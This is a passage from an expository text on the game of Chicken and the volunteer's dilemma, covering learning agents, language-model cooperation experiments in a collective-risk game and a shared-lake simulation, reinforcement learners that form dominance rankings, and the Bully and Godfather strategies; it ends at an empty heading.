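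Taylor pointed out that players may rush to bind themselves not to contribute. As in the two-player game, someone who has visibly ruled out contributing leaves the job to others. Seven of the ten fishermen can do this safely, for instance by signing on for a voyage that departs before the government decides. The remaining three know that protection depends on each of them. If an eighth man signs on, everyone loses the waters, and he gets 0 instead of the 4 he could have had by lobbying.

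Each man therefore wants to sign on if fewer than seven others do, and to stay if seven already have, so the rush is itself a game of Chicken. If the men sign on one at a time and in public, they can stop at seven. But a man who waits may lose his place, so several may commit at once. If each signs on independently with a probability of 0.7, an average of seven sign on, but 38% of the time eight or more do.

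### The volunteer's dilemma

In 1985 the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described a simple case he called the volunteer's dilemma. One contributor is enough, and anyone else who contributes gives up just as much. For example, several people may see an accident, and each could call an ambulance.

Let the good be worth b to each of n players, and let c be the cost of contributing, where b is greater than c. A player who contributes gets b − c for certain. If every player abstains with probability q, a player who abstains gets b unless all n − 1 others abstain too, for an average of b(1 − q^(n−1)). In the mixed equilibrium the two are equal, which gives

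q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)).

Nobody contributes when all n players abstain, which happens with probability

q^n = (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

| Group size | Each abstains (c/b = 0.5) | Nobody acts (c/b = 0.5) | Nobody acts (c/b = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 1% |
| 3 | 71% | 35% | 3% |
| 5 | 84% | 42% | 6% |
| 10 | 93% | 46% | 8% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% | 10% |

In equilibrium, the chance that all of a player's companions abstain is always c/b, whatever the group's size. The group's chance of failure is lower than that because the player may also help, but each player helps less often as the group grows, so the risk of failure rises towards c/b without reaching it. Ten people will usually get a task done when c is small relative to b, but they may not when c is close to b, even though any one of them would certainly have done it alone.

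In the mixed equilibrium, the average payoff is b − c in a group of any size, the same as for a person who does the job alone. A rule for choosing the volunteer would let the players benefit from each other's presence. If they drew lots, each would expect b − c/n, so the rule is worth more in a larger group. With b = 1 and c = 0.5, each would expect 0.75 in a group of two and 0.95 in a group of ten, compared with 0.5 in the mixed equilibrium.

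In the two-player volunteer's dilemma, the payoffs are T = b, R = b − c, S = b − c and P = 0. Since R equals S, the game lies on the boundary of Chicken. In the Snowdrift game R is higher, because two shovellers split the work. Splitting the cost among everyone who contributes also makes it less likely that nobody acts. When c/b is 0.5, that probability falls from 25% to 11% with two players, and from 46% to about 25% with ten.

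### Learners that respond to reward and penalty

Agents that learn by trial and error can divide into contributors and hold-outs without calculating any of these probabilities. Miklos Szilagyi of the University of Arizona simulated many-player Chicken with agents he called Pavlovian, which become more likely to repeat an action after a reward and less likely after a penalty. He applied the model to commuters in a large city who choose between driving and taking public transport.

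Merlone, Sandbank and Szidarovszky (2018), in *Applicability of the Analytical Solution to N-Person Social Dilemma Games*, set out the model in equations. If x is the share of agents that contribute, a contributor earns C(x) and a hold-out earns D(x):

C(x) = S + (R − S)x

D(x) = P + (T − P)x

In Chicken, the two lines cross at the share of yielders in the two-player mixed equilibrium.

Each agent has its own probability of contributing. If it contributes, it adds a fixed fraction of its payoff to that probability, and if it holds out, it subtracts a fixed fraction of its payoff. The program keeps the result between 0 and 1. When the two fractions are equal, the average probability stops changing if

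xC(x) = (1 − x)D(x).

Szilagyi found that the share of contributors either settles at a constant value or oscillates around a constant value. Merlone and colleagues linked the agents' behaviour to the sign of S. Most of their simulations used 2,500 agents that each started with a 0.5 probability of contributing, with R = 1 and P = −1. When S was negative and T was large enough, each agent kept changing its action, and its probability of contributing hovered around a steady value. When S was positive, each agent typically ended up either always contributing or never contributing.

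With T = 3 and S = −0.5, for example, the share of contributors settles around 24%. Contributors then lose 0.14 a round and hold-outs lose 0.04, so every agent becomes slightly less likely to repeat its last choice. With 2,500 agents, random choice alone moves the share of contributors by about one percentage point from round to round. The agents avoid the complete clash, in which each would lose 1, but they still lose 0.07 on average, although each would earn 1 if all contributed.

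If S is positive, contributing always brings a reward, and holding out does too as long as enough others contribute. Either action can therefore reinforce itself, and early luck largely determines which agents end up contributing, as it did with the two learners described earlier.

These agents judge a payoff by whether it is above or below zero, not by what the other action would have earned. Adding 1 to every payoff in the example gives T = 4, R = 2, S = 0.5 and P = 0. The equilibria stay the same, but the agents would now settle into fixed roles instead of fluctuating. An experimenter who uses such agents has to justify the zero point as well as the order of the payoffs.

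The same feature can make agents contribute when they would gain by holding out. With R = 1 and P = −1, the equation has no solution if T − S is less than 2, and Merlone and colleagues' agents all ended up contributing in this region. One example is a game of Chicken with T = 1.2 and S = −0.5. Each agent could raise its payoff from 1 to 1.2 by holding out, but it already earns a reward, so it has little tendency to change.

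Szilagyi and Somogyi, in *A systematic analysis of the N-person chicken game*, replaced these learners with agents that copy the action of the neighbour with the highest payoff. The share of contributors again either settled or oscillated. It probably oscillates because agents copy hold-outs when contributors are plentiful and copy contributors when they become scarce. Random choice cannot explain the oscillation under this rule.

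### Language models facing a collective risk

Language models can read the rules of a game and work out how many contributions the group needs. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them in a game designed to study collective decisions about climate change. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool and then sees what the others gave. If the pool reaches 120 units, players keep whatever they have left. Otherwise, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with probability p.

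To split the target equally, each player contributes 20 units, or 2 a round. On average, the group does best by contributing nothing if p is below one half, and by contributing exactly 120 if p is above it. Players who contribute nothing expect to keep 36 units each at p = 0.1 and 4 each at p = 0.9, compared with 20 each if they split the target equally.

The payoffs are not strictly those of Chicken. Whenever p is below 1, nobody contributing is an equilibrium, because a single player who gives all 40 units still leaves the pool 80 units short of the target. If players could choose only between an equal share and nothing, all six would have to contribute to reach the target, so nobody could rely on the others to cover their share.

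Chicken can still arise near the target. Suppose that all six players give 2 in each of the first nine rounds and four of them give 2 again in the last. The other two then need to supply the remaining 4 units between them. If each chooses between giving 4 and giving nothing, a player that gives keeps 18, and a player that gives nothing while the other gives keeps 22. If neither gives, each expects to keep 22(1 − p), which is 2.2 when p is 0.9. This is a volunteer's dilemma whenever p is above 0.18. The two could also reach the target by giving 2 each, but only if both do.

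#### Contributions at different levels of risk

Huynh and colleagues ran 3,950 games, starting with groups of six copies of the same model at 11 levels of risk. The basic prompt called the pool a "climate account" and stated that the group must reach the target, but it gave the players no individual goal. A second version used neutral wording and added that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff". The table shows the average contribution per player over the whole game.

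| Model | Basic prompt, no risk | Basic prompt, 10% and 90% risk combined | Stated goal, no risk | Stated goal, 10% risk | Stated goal, 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

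With the basic prompt, four models gave about an equal share at every positive level of risk. Four of the five also contributed when there was no risk, although this lowered their payoff and helped nobody. Huynh and colleagues therefore describe the models as cooperating without adapting. In the original experiment with people, groups reached the target in half of the games at 90% risk and in none at 10%.

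Alternatively, the models may have been averse to risk. A cautious player might prefer a guaranteed 20 to a 10% chance of losing everything. This could explain steady contributions when there was some risk, but not contributions at zero risk. Stating the goal nearly eliminated zero-risk contributions for two models and greatly reduced them for a third. Much of the apparent indifference to the stakes therefore came from a prompt that didn't specify the players' aim. Even with the goal, only GPT-5.6 Luna went from contributing little at low risk to contributing an equal share at high risk.

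In separate calls during some games, the researchers asked the models whether contributing an equal share and reaching the target paid more on average than contributing nothing and missing it. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answers with the risk, but their contributions hardly changed.

Similar averages could also produce very different outcomes. Qwen3-235B gave 2 units each round until the last, when it nearly always gave nothing, so its groups reached the target in only 2% of games. Grok 4.20's groups always reached the target but kept contributing afterwards. Its players kept an average of 5 units, compared with 20 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's players, whose groups also always reached the target.

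#### Responses to other players

The models adapted to their partners to some extent. Huynh and colleagues placed one model with five scripted players that always gave 0, always gave 2 or always gave 4. For every model except Grok 4.20, the type of partner accounted for 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions, while risk, including its interaction with partner type, accounted for at most 5%. For a player that always chose its best response, risk would account for half of the variation.

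GPT-5.6 Luna gave 4.5 units on average when its partners always gave 4, and 8.5 when they gave nothing. Qwen3-235B also gave more when its partners gave nothing, about 30 units instead of 20. Contributing more when others contribute less makes sense in Chicken, but here one player could not reach the target alone, so every unit given when partners gave nothing was wasted. A player might reasonably contribute at first to learn what its partners do, but Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 each gave more than 11 units in these games after the target had become impossible to reach. Some of this may have been due to poor arithmetic, because the prompt did not show the running total.

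In mixed groups, a single hold-out could make the group miss its target. Six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite players always reached the target, but when a Qwen3-235B player replaced one of them, the group reached it in only 11 of 30 games. The Gemini players split the target exactly, which left no margin for a missed contribution. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 or Grok 4.20 contributed more than needed and could absorb the shortfall. A single Grok 4.20 player was also enough for five Qwen3-235B players to reach the target in most games.

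Huynh and colleagues then used the measured payoffs to simulate a population in which agents copy those that earn more. If the whole population is one group of six, copying favours Qwen3-235B. Everyone in a group faces the same risk of catastrophe, so the agent that contributes least always has the highest expected payoff, even if its low contribution causes the group to fail. At 90% risk, groups selected this way reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for groups of models picked at random.

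In a population of 30 agents with randomly formed groups, copying instead favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk, because an agent could now earn more than members of groups that had failed. The switch occurred in populations as small as seven or eight agents. However, the winner could change if payoffs only weakly influenced copying or if the researchers removed one of the five models from the simulation.

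### Norms and punishment at a shared lake

In the collective-risk game, players cannot vote on a rule or fine someone who pays too little. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) lets language-model agents do both in a simulation of ten villagers who fish from the same lake. This is an appropriation problem, like the boats case, so an agent yields by limiting its catch.

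In each round, the agents do the following:

1. They choose how much effort to put into fishing, from 0 to 1. An agent's catch is proportional to its effort and to the number of fish in the lake.
2. They eat a fixed amount. An agent whose accumulated payoff falls below zero starves.
3. They can punish another agent by reducing its payoff.
4. They revise their own strategy after seeing others' efforts and payoffs, then propose and vote on a rule for the village.

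The fish that remain then reproduce. The lake holds at most 300 fish, and the stock grows fastest when it is half full. At the higher of the two growth rates, 0.6, the villagers can take 45 fish a round indefinitely, or 4.5 each. At the lower rate, 0.2, they can take only 1.5 each. The agents never see the equations and have to infer the effects of their actions from what happens. A run ends when the stock collapses, the first agent starves, or 50 rounds have passed.

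Without punishment, this game's incentives are closer to those of the Prisoner's Dilemma than to those of Chicken, and Gupta and colleagues do not call it Chicken. An agent that takes one more fish keeps all of it. If it leaves the fish in a half-full lake, the next round starts with about one more fish, which any of the ten agents may catch. An agent therefore usually does better by taking the fish, whatever the others do. In Chicken, an agent would gain by holding back even when the other nine fished as hard as they could, but here they would leave few fish to save. Punishment can change these incentives, since a fine of 10, the main value in the published settings, is more than twice an agent's sustainable catch at the higher growth rate.

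The researchers compared seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, with ten runs per condition. Each agent began with a short altruistic or selfish instruction, such as preserving the lake for future generations or taking as much as possible before others did. At the higher growth rate, groups of DeepSeek-R1 agents often lasted close to the 50-round limit, while groups of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o agents typically lasted about 30 rounds. Altruistic groups of smaller models sometimes fished too little and starved. At the lower growth rate, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B were the only pair of models that differed significantly.

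The rules the agents adopted give some idea of what happened. In example runs at the higher growth rate, the DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o villagers both began with a policy of maximum effort. By round 10, the DeepSeek-R1 villagers had lowered the limit to 0.6, while the GPT-4o villagers were still at 0.9 and reached 0.6 only by round 30. The DeepSeek-R1 villagers later set a range of 0.6 to 0.65, with penalties for breaking the rule and support for villagers at risk of starving.

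Gupta and colleagues also removed the vote, the information about other agents' success, or both. Groups with neither lasted 16.2 rounds on average, compared with 21.0 overall. Groups that could learn from successful neighbours but had no shared rule lasted 17.6 rounds. At a shared lake, as on the checkerboard described earlier, the agent with the highest payoff may be the one that takes the most from its neighbours, so copying it can make matters worse.

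The researchers say that voting without social learning sometimes beat the full system with both mechanisms, especially in selfish groups. They give averages of 38.2 and 27.1 rounds, but as labelled, these figures compare selfish groups that voted with all groups that voted, not with groups that had both mechanisms. The benefit also depended on the model. With voting alone, GPT-4o groups lasted 16.7 rounds, while the other models' groups averaged 32.3.

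The evidence on punishment comes from simpler agents with numerical rules, which depleted the lake faster when the researchers disabled punishment after 15 rounds. The researchers did not run this test on the language models, so it is unknown how much punishment helped the models survive. In the published settings, the villagers gave up nothing to punish, unlike the tit-for-tat programs in the tournament example, so they faced no second game of Chicken over who would enforce the rule.

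## Reinforcement learners that form a ranking

The villagers at the lake could discuss a rule and vote on it. Agents that cannot communicate may still arrive at a rule about who yields, if they can recognise each other and learn from their payoffs. In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) trained groups of such agents to play Chicken. The agents in each group formed dominance relationships, in which the same member of a pair always yields, and these usually formed a ranking of the whole group.

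### Six agents that see only their opponent

The simulation, called Chicken Coop, has six agents. In each round the program divides them into three random pairs, and each pair plays Chicken once with T = 5, R = 0, S = −2 and P = −10. Each agent sees only a number that identifies its opponent, with no record of earlier rounds or view of the other pairs. All agents start with the same abilities and payoffs.

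Each agent has its own neural network, which takes the opponent's number and returns a probability of holding out. A widely used learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the network after every 512 rounds, during which any two agents meet about 102 times. PPO compares the payoff from each action with an estimate of the expected payoff. It then makes actions that did better than expected more likely and those that did worse less likely.

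PPO also limits the size of each update, so that a lucky run doesn't change an agent's behaviour all at once. For example, if an agent holds out with probability 0.4, the settings in this study remove any incentive to move that probability above 0.52 or below 0.28 in one update.

An untrained agent holds out roughly half the time. Against such opponents, an agent loses 2.5 a round on average by holding out and 1 by yielding, so agents at first learn to yield more. Holding out becomes the better choice against any opponent that holds out less than 5/13 (about 38%) of the time. Once opponents yield that often, small differences between agents can grow, as they did between the two learners described earlier, until one member of a pair always holds out and the other always yields.

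### Measuring dominance

Rachum and colleagues define an agent's aggressiveness as the share of rounds in which it holds out. The rapport of two agents is the absolute difference between their aggressiveness towards each other. The name is confusing, because two agents that are equally aggressive towards each other have a rapport of zero. Two agents have a dominance relationship if their rapport is above 0.55.

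With these payoffs, a pair can pass that threshold and still do badly. If one agent holds out 78% of the time and the other 22%, their rapport is 0.56, but they clash in 17% of rounds. Together they lose about 1.5 a round, roughly what they would lose in the mixed equilibrium. At 90% and 10%, they gain a total of 0.7 a round, compared with 3 if the same agent always yields.

The sample populations seem to have gone well beyond the threshold. Their agents' overall aggressiveness settled at roughly even intervals between 0 and 1, as it would if each agent always held out against those ranked below it and always yielded to those above. Rachum and colleagues describe the intervals as sixths, but they should be fifths because each agent has only five opponents.

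### Almost every ranking is a straight line

Six agents make 15 pairs, and either member of a pair can dominate the other, so there are 2^15, or 32,768, possible patterns of dominance. In 720 of them, about 2%, the agents form a ranking in which each dominates every agent below it. There is one such pattern for each possible order of the six agents. The rest contain at least one cycle, such as A dominating B, B dominating C and C dominating A.

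Rachum and colleagues trained 300 populations, which settled into 248 different patterns. Only 17 of these patterns contained a cycle. If chance had determined each pair's relationship independently, nearly all of them would have.

Chance seems to have determined which agent got which rank. No pattern occurred in more than three populations. Assuming each pattern with a cycle occurred once, the other 283 populations had 231 different straight-line rankings. If all 720 possible straight-line rankings were equally likely, 283 populations would produce about 234 different ones on average. The agents' identifying numbers, which were the only thing that distinguished them at the start, therefore gave them no obvious advantage.

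### What a ranking earns

When one agent always yields, it gets −2 per round and the other gets 5, so the pair earns 3. The pair would earn nothing if both yielded, and would lose about 1.5 per round in the mixed equilibrium, where the agents clash in 15% of rounds. In a complete ranking no agents clash, but one member of every pair gets −2 each time they meet.

An agent's average payoff depends on how many of the other five it dominates. The table shows the case of a linear ranking that every agent follows perfectly.

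| Rank | Opponents it dominates | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1 | −0.6 |
| 6 | 0 | −2.0 |

The six agents earn 1.5 on average. In the mixed equilibrium every agent would average −0.77, so the ranking leaves everyone except the lowest agent better off. If everyone always yielded, each agent would earn 0, which is more than the lowest two earn under the ranking.

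The size of the gain depends on the payoffs Rachum and colleagues chose. In the 7/6/2/0 game, as shown earlier, one-sided yielding earns slightly less on average than the mixed equilibrium. Learners might well form a ranking there anyway, because each agent responds only to its own payoff. So the emergence of a ranking is not in itself evidence that it benefits the group.

### Why these agents cannot take turns

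Taking turns would also earn a pair 3 per round, and each agent would average 1.5. But these agents have neither the memory nor the shared signal that turn-taking requires. So between updates, an agent holds out against a given opponent with the same probability at every meeting.

The training also gives the agents no reason to take turns. Each game ends after a single round, so PPO credits an action only with the payoff from that round. Yielding in one game so that the opponent yields in the next would therefore count only as a loss of 2.

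Two agents without memory that hold out with the same probability do best by holding out 12% of the time, which earns them 0.17 each. This isn't an equilibrium, since either would gain by holding out more. A pair without memory or a signal can earn the full 3 only if one agent always holds out and the other always yields.

The group could still divide the gains more evenly, because an agent can treat each opponent differently. Three agents could each dominate three others, and the remaining three could each dominate two. The first three would average 2.2 and the others 0.8, so everyone would do better than if all yielded. Such a pattern must contain cycles, but the learners seldom produced them.

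### Blurring the opponents' identities

To test whether a ranking depends on recognising opponents, Rachum and colleagues sometimes replaced the opponent's number with a random one. They varied the chance of replacement from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points and trained ten populations at each level. The less reliably agents could identify each other, the lower their rapport. Because the researchers changed only this feature, the result is good evidence that recognition helps cause dominance relationships.

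Recognition matters most for the agents in the middle, which must hold out against some opponents and yield to others. An agent that cannot tell its opponents apart has to treat them all alike, but it can still behave differently from the other agents. With these payoffs, two agents that always hold out and four that always yield are in equilibrium even without recognition. Eight of the 15 pairs would then meet the definition of a dominance relationship. But the two hold-outs would clash whenever they met, and the four yielders would all yield to each other, so the average pair would earn 0.27 instead of 3.

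### How one relationship affects another

The near-absence of cycles needs an explanation, as it does in animals. *Hierarchical development of dominance through the winner-loser effect and socio-spatial structure* (van Haeringen and Hemelrijk, 2022) reports that researchers often attribute linear rankings to sophisticated abilities, such as watching others fight or inferring that if A beats B and B beats C, then A would beat C. The alternative is the winner–loser effect, in which winning a fight makes an animal more likely to win its next one, and losing makes it more likely to lose again.

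Chicken Coop agents cannot watch other pairs or learn who beat whom, so the first kind of explanation doesn't apply to them, but something like the winner–loser effect probably does. Each agent uses one network for all its opponents, so what it learns from playing one can change how it behaves towards the rest. An agent that happens to do well by holding out against B may become more willing to hold out against C and D too. Agents then differ in their general willingness to hold out, and if the more willing member of each pair comes to dominate, they form a linear ranking.

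Rachum and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but their transplant experiment supports it.

### Passing the ranking to newcomers

The researchers trained ten populations until each had a stable ranking. They then kept between zero and four experienced agents from a population and replaced the rest with untrained newcomers, each of which took over the number of the agent it replaced. They trained the newcomers in this group and compared the new ranking with the old. They repeated this 30 times per population for each number of experienced agents kept.

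Rachum and colleagues measured how faithfully the ranking was passed on by counting the share of pairs of newcomers in which the same number was dominant as before. By chance, the share would be 50%. With two experienced agents and four newcomers, they report a median of 80%. Four newcomers make only six pairs, so the median was presumably five out of six, or 83%.

Experienced agents can affect the outcome of a meeting between two newcomers, even though they take no part in it, through the habits each newcomer learns from playing against them. Suppose the old ranking ran from A at the top to F at the bottom, C and E remain, and newcomers take over the numbers of the other four. C and E both yield to the new A and B, which therefore learn to hold out. C holds out against the new D, but E yields to it. Both hold out against the new F, which learns to yield. If the newcomers carry these habits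 into their meetings with each other, A and B will dominate D and F, and D will dominate F. Only the order of A and B remains open, because C and E treat them alike.

This would account for the size of the effect. When two experienced agents come from random places in the ranking, an average of half of all newcomer pairs have at least one of them ranked between their two members. If the newcomers settled all of those pairs in the old order and the rest by chance, the mean share of pairs in the old order would be 75% and the median five out of six. If an agent's experience with one opponent had no effect on how it treated another, the share would stay at 50% however many experienced agents remained.

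Rachum and colleagues suggest that the newcomers could in turn teach a third population, and so on, until the ranking no longer depended on any particular agents. But errors would build up with each handover. If two agents stayed each time and their own relationships survived, about 90% of the 15 relationships would carry over. Relationships between agents close together in the ranking would change first.

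### How refusing to yield enforces the rule

A subordinate that refuses to yield to a dominant agent usually causes a clash and gets −10 instead of −2. Rachum and colleagues describe this as a sanction, and every agent except the lowest imposes it on those below. However, an agent punishes only disobedience towards itself, not towards others.

The dominant agent loses even more from the clash than the offender does, since it gets −10 instead of 5. The threat still works because the dominant agent chooses its action without knowing what the subordinate will do, so it never decides whether to retaliate. Holding out is its best choice as long as the subordinate yields more than 62% of the time. If a subordinate disobeys in one round out of ten, the dominant agent averages 3.5 by holding out and −0.2 by yielding.

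A subordinate could therefore overturn the relationship only by holding out more than 38% of the time, for long enough that the dominant agent learned to yield. It loses 8 with each attempt, so PPO trains it to try less often. An agent that anticipated how its opponent would learn might accept these losses to become dominant. Rachum and colleagues propose testing algorithms that take other agents' learning into account.

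In the transplant experiment, the threat may have been stronger than it would be in an ordinary population. The researchers describe training only the newcomers. If the experienced agents' networks did not change, those agents could not have learned to yield, however often the newcomers disobeyed.

### The comparison with hens and mice

Rachum and colleagues compare their agents with 14 groups of four white Leghorn hens, which other researchers had observed for two days. Among both the agents and the hens, average aggressiveness falls steadily from the top rank to the bottom, individuals tend to keep their ranks, and the order differs from group to group.

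The similarity in aggressiveness is weak evidence, because the averages for the agents include only populations with a straight-line ranking. In such a ranking, the top agent holds out against all five opponents, the next against four, and so on, so aggressiveness has to fall with rank. Data from a larger set of animals do support the idea that an agent treats all its subordinates alike. *Aggression heuristics underlie animal dominance hierarchies* (2018) covers 172 groups from 85 species, and in 77% of the groups, individuals spread their aggression evenly over lower-ranked opponents. In other groups, individuals concentrated it on opponents just below them or far below them. Agents in Chicken Coop have no reason to single out either kind of opponent, since the payoffs are the same against every opponent.

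The second comparison is with 20 groups of 12 male mice, observed over 22 days. For each rank, Rachum and colleagues calculated how often a single individual held it, rather than several individuals tied in a cycle. In both the mice and 30 populations of 12 agents, ties were rarest at the top and the bottom.

But this pattern would appear even if coin tosses decided every relationship. An agent holds the top place alone if it dominates all 11 others. To hold second place alone, it must dominate ten others, and the agent above it must dominate all 11. Coin tosses would therefore put a single agent in the top place about 90 times as often as in second place. The researchers also chose the learning rate that made the agents most closely resemble the mice. The match therefore shows that some setting of the simulation can reproduce the mouse data, but not that mice and agents form rankings in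 the same way.

### Learning rate and choice of algorithm

The learning rate determines how much an agent's network changes at each update. It was 0.000002 in the main experiment and 15 times as high in the comparison with mice. Preliminary runs at higher rates produced unstable rankings, in which an agent kept one rank for a while and then moved to another. The stable rankings in the 300 populations may therefore depend on slow learning.

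Rachum and colleagues point out that ranks change in nature too. *The dynamics of dominance*, a review of open questions about animal hierarchies by the biologists Strauss and Shizuka (2022), covers such changes. The causes may differ, though, because animals age, get injured and gain strength, whereas a Chicken Coop agent changes only in its network.

All the experiments also used a single algorithm. Rachum and colleagues did this to avoid mixing up the effects of different learning methods, and they leave other algorithms to future work. Their published code, *Chicken Coop*, includes commands for repeating each experiment.

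A later study, *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves* (Reddi and Vinnicombe, 2025), used a different algorithm and found a similar division of roles between two agents. Each agent had to reach the opposite side of a 64-by-64 grid without hitting the other. The agents used Q-learning with a neural network. They received a reward for arriving, a large penalty for a collision and a small penalty for every step.

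One agent learned to go straight to its target. The other learned to step aside first when the agents started face to face, and to wait when their paths crossed at right angles. Reddi and Vinnicombe had expected both agents to make equal detours. They report that the agent that went straight was the one that happened to find the reward first.

This makes it less likely that one-sided yielding is specific to PPO. However, the study had only two agents, so we cannot tell from it whether Q-learners would form a ranking. The game also differs slightly from Chicken because, in Reddi and Vinnicombe's simplified payoffs, an agent that makes a detour gets the same reward whether or not the other agent does too, so R equals S.

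Other recent work on artificial agents uses the word "hierarchy" for patterns of influence. *From Cooperation to Hierarchy* (2026) treats it as the direction in which information flows through a group, and measures it with a method that ecologists developed for food webs. *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective* (2025) calculates how strongly each agent's action depends on the state of every other agent. An agent is a leader if the others depend on it more than it depends on them. The agent that goes straight in the grid experiment would probably be a leader by this measure, since the other has to adjust to its movements. But the agents in the 2025 study pursue a common goal, so a follower may not be giving anything up.

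### Agents that differ in strength

*The establishment and maintenance of dominance hierarchies* (Tibbetts, Pardo-Sanchez and Weise, 2022) lists three influences on how animal hierarchies form: the animals' individual attributes, conventions and self-organising social dynamics. Chicken Coop leaves out the first, since no agent is better at fighting than another.

The biologist Olof Leimar had included it in a 2021 model, in which animals also learned by reinforcement. The animals met random opponents from their group, and both their learning and their rewards depended on differences in fighting ability. Rachum and colleagues explain that Leimar wanted to reproduce the behaviour of real animals, and that his model combined learning with genetic evolution. They themselves were looking for the simplest conditions under which a ranking would form.

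*Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution* (Leimar and Bshary, 2022) extended the model. The simulated animals lived in groups of eight, and each had up to ten contests with every other member in a season. Before each round, an animal got an imperfect impression of its opponent's strength. Fights caused damage, which weakened an animal in later fights and raised its risk of dying. An animal's rank affected how many offspring it had, and the offspring inherited traits such as how fast it learned.

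A hierarchy formed in all 12 versions of the main model, and most pairs settled their relationship in their first contest. Stronger animals usually ranked higher. The correlation between rank and fighting ability was between 0.85 and 0.89 in most versions, and between 0.75 and 0.80 when only the top animal gained offspring from its rank. Agents in Chicken Coop have no fighting ability that could determine their rank, so hierarchies of the same shape can sort individuals by strength or by luck.

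The model also explicitly represents the process that probably produces straight lines in Chicken Coop. An animal's willingness to fight has one part that applies to all opponents and another that applies only to the current opponent. An evolving trait sets the balance between the two, and so determines how much a win against one opponent makes the animal bolder towards others. Leimar found that very strong effects of this kind can slow or prevent the formation of a hierarchy, especially in larger groups. The experiment with blurred identities suggests the same, since an animal that applies every lesson to all its opponents acts as if it couldn't tell them apart.

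Leimar and Bshary also removed every cost of fighting. They report, without showing the data, that the animals then kept fighting and formed no hierarchy. This is probably because a contest is no longer Chicken when the prize is worth more than the cost of a fight.

A Chicken Coop agent also has no way to avoid a contest, and it values its payoffs exactly as the researchers set them. Neither is true of the evolving animals. When only the top rank brought extra offspring and most offspring didn't depend on rank, low-ranking animals evolved to give up early, which spared them much of the damage. McNamara, Dall and colleagues (2024), in *The evolutionary consequences of learning under competition*, found that learners in Hawk-Dove and similar games readily evolve biases in how they value different actions. An agent that overvalued holding out would give way less easily, and its opponents might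 then learn to yield to it. If agents differed in this bias, rank could depend on it as well as on luck.

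## Agents that hold out, and agents built to avoid a clash

In Chicken Coop, luck seems to have decided which member of a pair came to dominate, because all the agents learned in the same way. An agent can rely less on luck if it refuses to adjust, or if it learns to influence how its opponent learns. Other researchers have taken the opposite approach and changed what agents value, so that many prefer to yield.

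### How a fixed hold-out exploits a learner

Suppose one agent in the 7/6/2/0 game always holds out, and its opponent is a learner that favours whichever action has earned it more. The learner gets 2 when it yields and 0 when it holds out, so it comes to yield nearly every time. The first agent then earns 7, the highest payoff in the game, in nearly every round.

While the learner is still resisting, the hold-out gets 0 from each clash, 2 points less than it would get by giving way. Once the learner yields, the hold-out earns 5 points more per round than if it had given way itself. If the learner yielded after a hundred clashes, the hold-out would be 200 points behind and would make up the loss in 40 rounds.

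Holding out is a form of commitment, like the fishermen signing on for a voyage so that others have to lobby. The fishermen have to show others that they are committed, whereas a learner discovers from its own payoffs that a hold-out is committed.

### Bully and Godfather

In *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, Littman and Stone (2002) tested a strategy of this kind, which they called Bully. Bully always plays the action that gives it the highest payoff when the opponent makes its best reply. In Chicken, Bully always holds out, because the opponent's best reply is then to yield, which gives Bully T. If Bully yielded, the opponent's best reply would be to hold out, and Bully would get only S.

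The opponents were two kinds of Q-learner, one with no memory of earlier rounds and one that remembered its own last action. Both chose at random in a tenth of rounds, to keep exploring. The payoffs were 3.5, 3, 1.5 and 1. Each game lasted 30,000 rounds, and the table gives the average payoff over the last 5,000 rounds across 100 repetitions.

| Agent | Its payoff against a learner without memory | Its payoff against a learner with memory |
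|---|---|---|
| Bully | 3.38 | 3.37 |
| Godfather | 2.85 | 2.95 |
| Learner without memory | 2.45 | 2.39 |
| Learner with memory | 2.54 | 2.87 |

Bully did about as well as it could against a learner that explores in a tenth of rounds. Such a learner holds out by chance in a twentieth of rounds, which limits Bully's average payoff to 3.375. The learner would average about 1.48.

When two learners without memory met, one usually ended up holding out and the other yielding, and chance determined which. Two learners with memory yielded to each other most of the time, which surprised Littman and Stone. But every few dozen rounds, one learner tried holding out and did well at first. Its opponent then adapted, holding out no longer helped, and both went back to yielding.

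Godfather is a more cooperative strategy that generalises tit-for-tat. It looks for a pair of actions that would give both players more than they can guarantee themselves, and in this game each player can guarantee itself 1.5. Mutual yielding does this, so Godfather plays tit-for-tat in Chicken. The learner with memory could connect the punishment to its own last action, and it learned to yield almost all the time.

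Godfather earned less than Bully against the learners, but Littman and Stone suggest Godfather may be safer. Two Godfathers would yield to each other and earn 3 each, while two Bullies would clash in every round and earn 1 each. If a Godfather met a Bully, they would clash from the second round on.

Littman and Stone conclude that Chicken rewards an agent for acting stupid. An opponent gives way to an agent that seems unable to learn, so two clever agents may each put off learning for as long as possible. They call this contest a kind of "meta-game of chicken". An agent can also benefit from seeming unable to understand threats, because an opponent then has no reason to carry them out.

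### Anticipating how an opponent will learn

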